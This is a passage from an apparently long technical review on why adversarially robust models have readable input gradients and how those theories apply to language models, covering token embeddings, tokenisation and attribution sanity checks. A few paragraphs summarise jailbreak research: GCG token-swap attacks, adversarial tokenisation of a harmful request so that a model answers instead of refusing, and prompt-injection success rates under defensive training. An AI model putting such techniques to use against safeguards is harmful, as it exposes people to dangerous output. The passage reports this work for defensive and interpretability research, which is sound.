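A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, including non-robust ones. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features, because the attack can make them point to the wrong label. For vision, Casper favoured the explanation that standard gradients look like noise because of non-robust features, and that robust training leaves features that people also use.

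To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked like the original with wrong labels. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help classify real images.

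Some visible features might have leaked into the perturbations and helped the new network. In a second version, the new label depended on the original class, so every dog image might be labeled "cat", for example. Relying on visible features would then give the wrong answer on the test set, but the network's accuracy was still 43.7%.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random relabelling on five sets of medical images and got accuracies well above chance on all five. Robust networks were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate than standard ones on ordinary test images, but on four of the five sets they were more accurate when the images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded.

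Ilyas and colleagues also gave a mathematical example of how robust training changes the gradient. In it, two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier computes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ.

Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the two coordinates are independent, with variances 1 and 0.01. Both coordinates are equally informative, since each mean is one standard deviation from zero. The classes differ mostly in the first coordinate, but the gradient is (1, 10), which points almost entirely along the second. An attacker can cancel the second coordinate's information with a shift of only 0.1.

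Robust training in this model has the same effect as raising the variances, especially the small ones. If they became 2 and 1.01, the gradient would be about (0.5, 0.1), much closer to the line joining the two classes. The classifier would also lose accuracy on clean inputs, because it would make little use of an informative coordinate. The general theorem compares the least favourable choices of μ, so it does not guarantee a better gradient for every pair of classes.

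The theory depends on the surviving features being ones that people use, which the definition of robustness does not guarantee. A pattern can withstand a pixel change of 8/255 and still be meaningless to people. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and conclude that training models to be both robust and interpretable will require building in human assumptions. The perturbation set is one such assumption.

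*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), however, reports that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness when a network learns by methods other than ordinary supervised classification. That paper also found that training on robust features alone may not make a network robust, according to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023). These findings weaken the broader claim about the data, but a classifier could rely on patterns that are useful only for its own task, and adversarial training could still remove them.

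The distinction between readable and unreadable is also less sharp than the theory implies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels computers gave to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

### Robustness off the data manifold

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but choosing those numbers at random almost always produces something that looks like static. The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Starting from any photograph, some directions of change run along the surface, such as turning the object slightly, while others lead away from it, such as adding static.

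Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients look meaningful when a model is more robust to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. Small random noise u changes the output by about ∇f·u. Averaging the squared change over all directions gives a quantity proportional to ‖∇f‖², and averaging over only the off-manifold directions gives one proportional to ‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. For very small noise, therefore,

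$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

If off-manifold noise has little effect on the model's output, the gradient must lie mostly along the manifold. This follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, so the theory still has to explain why robust training produces this pattern and why directions along the manifold look meaningful.

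Srinivas and colleagues note that a penalty on gradient size applies equally in every direction, whereas the training images all lie on the data manifold. The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, but it can lose sensitivity off the manifold without classifying the training images any worse. The penalty therefore reduces off-manifold sensitivity first. The researchers call this an informal argument and rely on experiments to support it.

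On the second, they consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the exact probability of every image under every class. The gradient of its log-probability for class i is

$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$$

Every term on the right points along the data manifold, so the gradient does too. If the background is independent of the class, it adds the same vector d to every ∇log p(x | j). Since the probabilities sum to 1, its total contribution is d − d = 0, and only the parts of the image that carry information about the class remain in the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues call the corresponding surface the signal manifold, and hypothesise that a gradient looks meaningful exactly when it lies along this manifold.

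To test this on CIFAR-10, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate 128 on-manifold directions at each photograph. They then trained networks with increasing robustness and found three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Look like noise |
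| Moderate ("Bayes-aligned") | Low | Still high | High | Look most meaningful |
| Excessive | Low | Low | Falls sharply | Look less meaningful again |

The pattern was the same for adversarial training, gradient penalties and randomised smoothing, which fits Kaur and colleagues' evidence that readable gradients do not depend on one training method. Unlike the linear theory, this theory also predicts that too much robustness makes gradients worse.

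Srinivas and colleagues scored how meaningful a gradient looked by measuring its visual similarity to ∇log p(x | y), as estimated by an image-generating diffusion model. This avoids judging pictures by eye, but the diffusion model's gradient is an imperfect stand-in for the ideal classifier's because it also covers the background, which under the theory does not affect the ideal classifier.

Signal and background may also not be separable in practice. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background often carries information about the label, so even the Bayes-optimal gradient would highlight most of the image and explain little.

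Other work gives mixed support for the manifold account. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that standard training leaves two-layer ReLU networks more vulnerable off the manifold when the data has fewer dimensions than the input space. But *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) argues that a classifier sometimes needs directions in which the data barely varies. For example, wing size separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird may have smaller wings than a large insect, so the classifier also needs to detect a beak. Removing sensitivity to such a direction would reduce accuracy.

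### Gradients as normals to the decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, asked when a gradient correctly describes the nearest decision boundary. The normal to a boundary is the direction perpendicular to it, which is the shortest way across. For a linear classifier, the gradient is always normal to the boundary. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions, so the gradient at an image may be normal to a boundary that would exist only if the linear function in that image's region continued beyond it.

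Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary and n the gradient there, which Wang and colleagues take as the normal. If the gradient g changes by at most λ per unit of distance, then

$$\lVert n - g(x)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

A steady gradient therefore stays close to the boundary normal. Robustness makes the gradient steadier, which tightens this bound, but it also moves the boundary further away, which loosens it. For the bound to tighten overall, the gradient has to become steadier faster than the distance grows. Wang and colleagues proved that this happens for a one-layer network under randomised smoothing, but they have no such proof for adversarially trained deep networks.

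They measured both quantities in ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The average distance to the nearest boundary they could find rose from 0.55 in the standard network to 2.62 in one trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3. The average difference between the gradient and the boundary normal fell from 8.48 to 0.41. But this difference is absolute, and robust training usually shrinks gradients, which would reduce it even if the angle stayed the same. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) provides more direct support. It found that robust training reduced normalised curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes relative to its size, by a factor of more than a thousand.

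Another gap is that Wang and colleagues use the gradient of one class score as the normal, while in a network with many classes the true normal is the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

Unlike the feature and manifold accounts, this theory is mainly about faithfulness. It explains why a robust model's gradient would identify the changes that flip its decision, but not why those changes would look like ears or whiskers. Wang and colleagues found indirect evidence of a link. When a standard network's gradient was closer to the boundary normal, more of the attribution tended to fall inside the box people drew around the object. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.46 on two measures, but weak or negative on two others.

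They also computed attributions directly from the nearest boundary, and these were more concentrated on the object even in a standard network. A better attribution method may therefore provide some of the benefit of robust training.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. It differs from the data manifold, which contains only natural images.

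To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network reached the required confidence. They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is k. For CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 in a standard network and about 250 in the most robust networks. For natural images of a class, it was about 10.

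The word "exponential" refers to how the number of possible inputs grows with dimension. If each direction allowed only two distinguishable values, 10 dimensions would give about a thousand inputs and 3,060 would give about 10⁹²¹. Almost every image is close to some member of a set this large, which would explain why a tiny perturbation can move a photograph of a dog into the "cat" set. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random images.

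Most samples looked like noise, even in robust networks. The most robust network shown classified 71% of images correctly under attack, and it produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer in classes with ratios between 80 and 140. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced no recognisable samples, yet Tsipras and colleagues saw readable gradients in a CIFAR-10 network that was about as robust. So a network's gradients can look meaningful at real photographs even if the network also confidently classifies a lot of noise.

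The dimension and distance results are not independent confirmations of the theory, because sampling stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small change is enough to make it confident, almost all the starting noise remains and the participation ratio is high. Salvatore and colleagues also do not derive what the gradients look like from the size of these sets. But they reach each sample by following gradients, so a recognisable sample shows that those gradients led to a meaningful image.

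### What these theories would require of a language model

Each theory extends to language models only if certain premises hold:

- For the linear account, the model's output must be close to linear in the token embeddings, with small bias terms. A gradient that resembles the input embedding must also tell a reader something.
- For the feature account, text must contain useful patterns that small changes to the embeddings can reverse, and the patterns that survive robust training must be ones that people use when they read.
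- For the manifold account, realistic inputs must lie near a low-dimensional surface in embedding space, and directions along it must correspond to changes in meaning. Part of the text must be irrelevant to the output, and training must stop short of excessive robustness.
- For the boundary account, the gradient must stay steady up to the nearest point where the output changes, and that change must be one worth explaining.
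- For the misalignment account, robust training must shrink the set of inputs that produce a given output towards those a person would accept. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that this set is very large in standard language models, with exponentially many gibberish sequences that make any given next token likely.

All five theories concern a model's inputs and outputs. To conclude that a robust language model is easier to reverse-engineer, one would also have to assume that more meaningful input gradients come with simpler internal computations.

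## How tokens differ from pixels

Theories of readable image gradients concern small changes to an input. Images allow such changes, since a pixel can become one brightness level lighter and the result is still an image. Text does not, because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2) and can only stay the same or be replaced by another token.

### Swapping one token for another

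Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, illustrate the problem with the word "robust". Someone who wants to change it slightly can alter a letter or choose a near-synonym, but neither is a systematic way to raise a model's loss. The gradient at least gives an estimate. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding, then replacing the embedding e_old with e_new changes the loss by about

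$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g$$

This treats the loss as linear between the two embeddings, so it works only if the slope stays about the same from one to the other.

For example, suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, with e_old = (1, 0) and g = (−0.2, 0.5). Suppose also that the loss has a curvature of −0.4 in every direction, so that the slope falls by 0.4 for each unit of distance. The true change is then the estimate minus 0.2 times the squared distance:

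| New embedding | Difference from old | Squared distance | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.164 |
| (−1, 0.4) | (−2, 0.4) | 4.16 | 0.60 | −0.232 |

The estimate for the nearby token is only slightly too high. The estimate for the distant token is three times as large as that one, but swapping in the distant token would lower the loss. In the direction of the distant token, the estimate has the right sign only up to a distance of 1.47, and the token is 2.04 away.

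On images, PGD limits this error by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. An attack on text cannot take small steps, because there is no token halfway between one token and another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common attack on language models, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps and then runs the model on the resulting texts. This is slow, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that one GCG attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Trying every combination is infeasible, because a sentence of m words with n alternatives for each has (n + 1)^m versions. For 20 words with five alternatives each, that is almost four quadrillion.

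A small distance between embeddings also doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced tokens in 500 film reviews with their nearest neighbours and found that the swaps that moved the embeddings least mostly involved punctuation marks and numbers. Changing a comma rarely matters, but changing "2 out of 10" to "9 out of 10" reverses the verdict.

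A token's gradient describes how the loss responds to tiny changes in the token's embedding, which no text can produce. Someone looking at a saliency map usually wants to know what would happen if a word were different or missing. The gradient predicts this well only if the loss is close to linear over the whole distance between the original input and the changed one.

### What lies inside the perturbation radius

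Adversarial training in embedding space lets the attack move each token's embedding anywhere within a small ball around its original position. Xhonneux and colleagues, like Elimadi, set the radius at 5 to 10% of the average embedding length. Across five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, they used 10% for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 7.5% for Zephyr-7B, and 5% for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, provide measurements that show whether such a ball contains any other token. For 4,096 random tokens in each of eight language models, they found the other token whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. If the highest cosine for a token with embedding e is c, then every other token is at least this far away:

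$$\lVert e\rVert\,\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

Applied to four of the eight models, the formula gives these minimum distances, as a share of the token's own embedding length:

| Model | Highest cosine, median token | Minimum distance | Highest cosine, 99th percentile | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 98% | 0.51 | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.32 | 95% | 0.68 | 73% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 91% | 0.68 | 74% |
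| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.48 | 88% | 0.81 | 59% |

Of the eight models, Moonlight has the closest neighbouring tokens. Even in Moonlight, 99% of tokens have no other token within 59% of their embedding length, so a ball around a token with a radius of 5 to 10% of that length almost always contains no other token.

The radius depends on the average embedding length, so a token with an unusually short embedding could still have a neighbour inside its ball. For this to happen in Moonlight, the embedding of a token at the 99th percentile would have to be shorter than about 17% of the average. Lengths seem to vary little in at least one other model. The forum post *Mapping the semantic void* found that nearly all embeddings in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, have a length close to 2.

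Jia and colleagues did not measure GPT-2 Small or the five models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained. But a ball around a token's embedding with a radius of 10% of that embedding's length can contain another token's embedding only if the cosine between the two is at least 0.995, far above any value in the table.

Radii are also small compared with the distances between tokens or words in smaller models and under other distance measures. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied BERT-tiny, a very small language model, under the ℓ∞ rule, and their radii were only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest token. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compared its radius with the distances between words and their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. The radius in its toy classifier was well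 below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing.

A perturbed embedding also remains closest to its original token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped perturbed embeddings back to the nearest token and recovered the original text. A perturbation 10% as long as the embedding can turn it by at most 6°. The nearest neighbour of a Llama token at the 99th percentile is 47° away, so the embedding would have to turn by more than 23° before the neighbour became the better match. Random noise is even less likely to change the match. Jia and colleagues found that, in another of their eight models, the noise had to be about 14 times as long as the embedding before the original token stopped being the best match half the time.

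Even inside the ball, Elimadi's attack raised the standard GPT-2's loss by 1.64 nats, which makes the correct next token about five times less likely on a typical prediction. One reason is that the attack moves every embedding, whereas a token swap moves only one. If the attack moves 200 embeddings by 10% of their length each, the total change has a length of 0.1 × √200 ≈ 1.41 embedding lengths. A single token swap produces the same total change if the old and new embeddings are equally long and at right angles.

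Training a model to withstand small embedding changes may help against real text attacks, but the evidence is mixed. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it made all five of their models much better at resisting attempts to make them answer harmful requests, and that it used 299 times less computation than an earlier method that trained on GCG attacks. They argued that robustness to small embedding changes extends to text attacks. In image models, the effect of robust training also extended to changes much larger than those used in training.

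*SecPO* (2026) got a worse result for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. Across six versions of embedding-space training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attacks succeeded 2.2 to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. Altinisik and colleagues also found that BERT models that classify film reviews were more robust after training on changed text than after training on changed embeddings. They mention earlier work in which embedding-space training did better with no limit on the size of the perturbation, as one might expect if the usual limits are too small.

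A model could behave smoothly inside every ball without treating different wordings more sensibly, which is a danger for interpretability. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two attention heads in BERT-tiny. They tried to prove that each head would keep giving the most attention to the same token. This test did not distinguish the heads inside the ball. When they repeated it over a region built from the embeddings of five paraphrases of a sentence, one head passed in 43 to 57% of cases and the other in 0 to 57%, depending on the set of paraphrases.

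### Turning a token gradient into something readable

Unlike an image gradient, a token gradient cannot be displayed as a picture. The gradient for a 20-token sentence in GPT-2 Small has 15,360 numbers, which a typical saliency map reduces to 20, one per token.

One way to do this is to take the length (norm) of each token's gradient. The norm is the fastest rate at which a tiny change to the embedding can raise the loss. It has no sign, and the direction of fastest increase may not lead towards any token. In the worked example, where g = (−0.2, 0.5), the norm is 0.54.

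Another method, called gradient times input, takes the dot product e·g of the embedding and its gradient. This score does have a sign. With e = (1, 0), it is −0.2, so replacing the embedding with zeros should raise the loss by about 0.2. But this is again a first-order estimate over a long distance. With the curvature from the example, the true change in loss is 0.2 − 0.2 × 1² = 0. An embedding of zeros is also not normally a token, so the score does not measure the effect of deleting the word.

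The two scores can rank tokens differently. Suppose a second token in the sentence has the embedding (0, 1) and the gradient (0.1, 0.3). The gradient's norm is 0.32, lower than the first token's 0.54, but its gradient times input is 0.3, which is larger in magnitude than the first token's −0.2. A saliency map would shade the first token darker if it used norms and the second darker if it used gradient times input. Researchers have to choose a score before comparing the maps of a standard and a robust model, and the result may depend on the choice.

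A third option keeps more of the information by projecting the gradient onto the vocabulary: take the dot product of g with every token's embedding, then list the tokens with the highest scores. In the example, the nearby token scores −0.01, the distant token 0.40 and the original −0.20. Subtracting the original's score from the other two gives 0.19 and 0.60, the same as the swap estimates. The list therefore ranks replacements by their estimated increase in loss, and it puts the distant token first even though that swap would lower the loss.

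A list of words is easier to read than 768 numbers, but it can look more meaningful than it is. Every vector, even a random one, has nearest tokens. Those of a random vector tend to be unrelated to each other, so a list with a clear theme is some evidence that the gradient carries meaning. The vocabulary can also distort the list. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), the tokens that are near neighbours of unusually many others are junk.

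### Do token embeddings lie on a manifold?

The theory that robustness off the data manifold makes gradients readable can apply to language only if text also has a data manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings lie on a manifold.

Close up, a manifold looks like flat space with a fixed number of dimensions. If points are spread evenly, doubling the radius of a circle on a flat surface multiplies the number of points inside by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball in three dimensions multiplies the number by 8. Robinson and colleagues counted how many tokens lie within each distance of a given token and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance. Near a point on a manifold, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the number of dimensions. If the slope changed significantly,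 they rejected the manifold hypothesis for that token.

They also tested a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which may have more dimensions at short distances than at long ones. A sheet of paper is similar, being three-dimensional at distances below its thickness but nearly two-dimensional at larger ones. The slope may then fall as the distance grows, but it may not rise. They ran this second test separately for small and large radii and rejected the following numbers of tokens:

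| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Not on a manifold | Not on a fibre bundle (small radius) | Not on a fibre bundle (large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The test rejected only about one token in a thousand. With a significance threshold of 0.001, uncorrected tests would reject about the same share by chance, so the result depends on correcting for the number of tokens tested. Robinson and colleagues report that they made this correction, and their smallest p-values in the manifold test are below one in a million. Many of the rejected tokens are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word. Some have several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb.

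The estimated number of dimensions also varies a lot between tokens, although a connected manifold should have the same number everywhere. In GPT-2 at small radii, a quarter of tokens have estimates of 20 or less and another quarter have estimates of 531 or more. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) had already found large differences like these and suggested that the tokens form a stratified manifold, which is made of joined pieces with different numbers of dimensions.

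These tests do not rule out every kind of smooth surface. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a manifold that bends sharply enough could produce the same changes in slope. For the tokens that passed, the test gives no evidence either way. The tests also cover only the embeddings of single tokens, not the activations inside the model. The researchers prove that under certain conditions a generic transformer carries the irregularities through to its output, even with a long context. But a trained transformer might not behave like a generic one, and the theorem does not give the size of the effect.

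The manifold account of gradients has problems even if the tests are wrong about particular tokens. The account splits the gradient into a part along the surface and a part pointing away from it. At a sharp point or a junction between pieces, the surface has no single set of directions along it, so the split has no clear meaning. Elsewhere, one could draw a smooth surface through the embeddings, but, unlike with photographs, a small step along it would not reach another realistic input.

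The account might still work for activations deeper in the model, or if it compared a token with plausible replacements instead of using small steps. The explanations based on linear classifiers and on the decision boundary do not need a manifold, so these tests do not affect them.

Token embeddings also have a lot of structure without forming a manifold. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) approximated each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours and found that, for most tokens, the weights were very similar across language models. This similarity means the neighbourhoods probably reflect something about language, so a gradient that points from a token towards its neighbours could be meaningful. But close neighbours are rare. In the eight models that Jia and colleagues measured, a token has on average between 0.4 and 12 others with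 a cosine similarity above 0.3, depending on the model.

### One text, many tokenisations

The pixels of an image are fixed, but a model can receive the same text as different sequences of tokens. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) gives the example of "Hotwire a car", which a tokeniser divides into four tokens: "Hot", "wire", "a" and "car". The same characters can also form seven tokens, with "Hot" split into "H" and "ot", "wire" into "w" and "ire", and "car" into "c" and "ar". Training normally uses only the tokeniser's own division, which the paper calls canonical.

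To measure how much the division matters, Wolf and colleagues split single tokens in 20 sentences and recorded how well the model OLMo-2-7B predicted a chosen continuation. They tried all 526 splits the vocabulary allowed. The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats, making the continuation about 10% less likely, and 39.2% of splits lowered the loss. The worst split raised it by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that raised the loss, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total increase.

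The effects of several splits did not combine in a consistent way. Wolf and colleagues applied up to 20 splits in random order to 16 of the sentences, and the loss rose for every sentence. In nine sentences, each further split raised the loss by more than the last, while in four it raised the loss by less. Differences between sentences accounted for 43% of the variation in the loss, and the choice of splits accounted for 21%.

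An attacker can also search for a tokenisation of a harmful request that makes a model answer when it would normally refuse. The text a person reads stays the same, but the number of tokens can change. Embedding-space training does not directly cover this attack, or attacks that add words to a prompt, because it moves each embedding within a ball and keeps the number of embeddings fixed.

Wolf and colleagues trained models to behave the same way however a prompt was split into tokens. This made the models more robust to adversarial tokenisation but somewhat less accurate on benchmarks. The training had to include harmful prompts. When it used only harmless ones, OLMo-2's activations on retokenised harmful prompts moved most of the way towards those on the canonical versions, but the attack's success rate fell only from 40% to 31.5%. Activations can therefore become much more similar without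 a comparable gain in robustness.

Tokenisation creates a practical problem for saliency maps too. The word "wire" gets one score if it is a single token, but two if it is split into "w" and "ire". Someone who wants a score for the whole word then has to decide how to combine the two, such as by adding them or taking the larger one. The model also computes different gradients for the two versions, so even a sensible method of combining the scores may not match the single-token score.

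Models undo some of these differences. Wolf and colleagues describe earlier research in which attention combined the pieces of a word at its last token within the first few layers. MLP blocks then produced a vector close to the embedding the whole word would have had as a single token. After these layers, the activations depend less on how the tokeniser divided the text.

### Gradients at later layers

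Gradients with respect to later activations may therefore be easier to read than those with respect to the input embeddings. The mathematics of the output layer gives another reason to expect this. A language model computes each token's score by taking the dot product of its last activation vector h with a vector D_k for that token. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, show that, ignoring normalisation, the gradient of the loss at this point is

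$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_{k} p_k D_k - D_t$$

Here p_k is the probability that the model gives to token k, and t is the correct token. The gradient is a weighted sum of token vectors, so projecting it onto the vocabulary is a natural way to read it. If the model gives the correct answer, "Paris", a probability of 0.1, the vector for "Paris" has a weight of −0.9 and all other token vectors have positive weights that add up to 0.9. Moving h against the gradient raises the score of "Paris". The residual stream carries the gradient back to earlier layers, but each layer adds further terms, so less of this simple structure may remain at the input.

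Katz and colleagues used this idea to read weight gradients, which show how training would change the model's weights. An MLP block in GPT-2 Small contains two matrices of about 2.4 million weights each, so its gradients are too large to inspect directly. But a weight matrix's gradient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\top}\,\delta_i$$

For each of the n tokens in the prompt, xᵢ is the matrix's input vector and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output vector. A ten-token prompt therefore gives only ten pairs of vectors to examine. For each matrix, one vector in every pair has the same dimension as the residual stream, so Katz and colleagues could project it onto the vocabulary.

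In one example, Katz and colleagues computed the gradients that would teach a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". For the first matrix in an MLP block, the projection gave the token "team", which reflects the block's input. For the second matrix, the gradient would shift the block's output towards "Paris". They call this process "imprint and shift". It explains how a training step stores a fact, but it does not show how much each word of the prompt contributed to an answer, as a saliency map is meant to.

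Gradients at hidden layers can strongly affect a model's output, but experiments suggest that the meaning of the text they come from is a poor guide to that effect. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M that had unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. For one feature in each pair, they took a text that strongly activated it, computed a gradient for the most activating token at the feature's layer, and added that gradient to the model's activations. This shifted the model's predictions towards words associated with the other feature, about ten times as strongly as adding the SAE feature's own direction did. Gradients from texts about the other feature shifted predictions towards those words less than gradients from the unrelated texts did.

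## Whether attributions in language models can be trusted

Comparing the saliency maps of a standard and a robust language model is useful only if the attribution method describes each model accurately. Researchers have tested the common methods in several ways, and their conclusions about a method often depend on the test.

### Attribution formulas

Most attribution methods for text start from the gradient of a score f, such as the logit of the predicted class or the next token. If eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the two per-token scores from the previous section are

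$$\text{gradient norm}_i=\left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert_2,\qquad \text{gradient times input}_i=e_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

Both attributions use the gradient at a single point, so they fail when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score f rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both attributions are zero, even though setting x to zero would lower the score by 1.

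Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, often a vector of zeros, to the real input e:

$$\text{IG}_i=(e_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\big(b+\alpha(e-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. In general, the attributions of all tokens add up to f(e) − f(b).

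Integrated gradients may not divide a score sensibly between tokens. If f = x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1, the method gives each input 0.5, but setting either one to zero removes the whole score. The result also depends on the baseline.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that an attribution method should pass before anyone relies on it. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. A map that stays the same throughout cannot depend on anything the network learned. The networks they tested included Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

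When layers of the network were randomized, plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions changed so much that the correlation between rankings by signed attribution fell to about zero almost immediately. Multiplying by the input copies some of the image into the map regardless of the gradient.

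In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the networks' attribution maps with those of normally trained networks. Plain gradients again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of a digit. Gradient times input and integrated gradients changed sign in places but still showed the digit clearly, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the maps for legitimate ones.

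These results support the early image experiments on robustness in one respect, because Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients without multiplying them by the image. The outlines they saw in robust networks were therefore not copied from the input by that multiplication. Such copying may also be less of a problem in text, because token embeddings have nothing like the black background around a digit.

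### Objections to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the tasks used in sanity checks confound the results. Using simple tasks of their own, they showed that some of the conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks rather than faults of the attribution methods. For example, all the variation between images of handwritten digits is on or near the digit, so a network trained on the true labels and one that memorises random labels must both use that region. A faithful map could then highlight the digit for both networks.

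*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises randomising from the top layer down. While only the top layers are random, the lower ones still respond to the same edges and textures, so even a faithful map need not change completely. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the choice of random weights matters too. In its image experiments, which used one standard way of drawing the weights, every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responded to randomisation, including integrated gradients once the multiplication by the input was left out.

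The two tests can detect a method that ignores the model, but passing them does not show that a method is faithful. A method that returned new random noise each time would pass both, because its maps would always change. Plain gradients also pass, yet Shah and colleagues found that these gradients can rank pixels worse than chance in standard image networks.

### Tests on text

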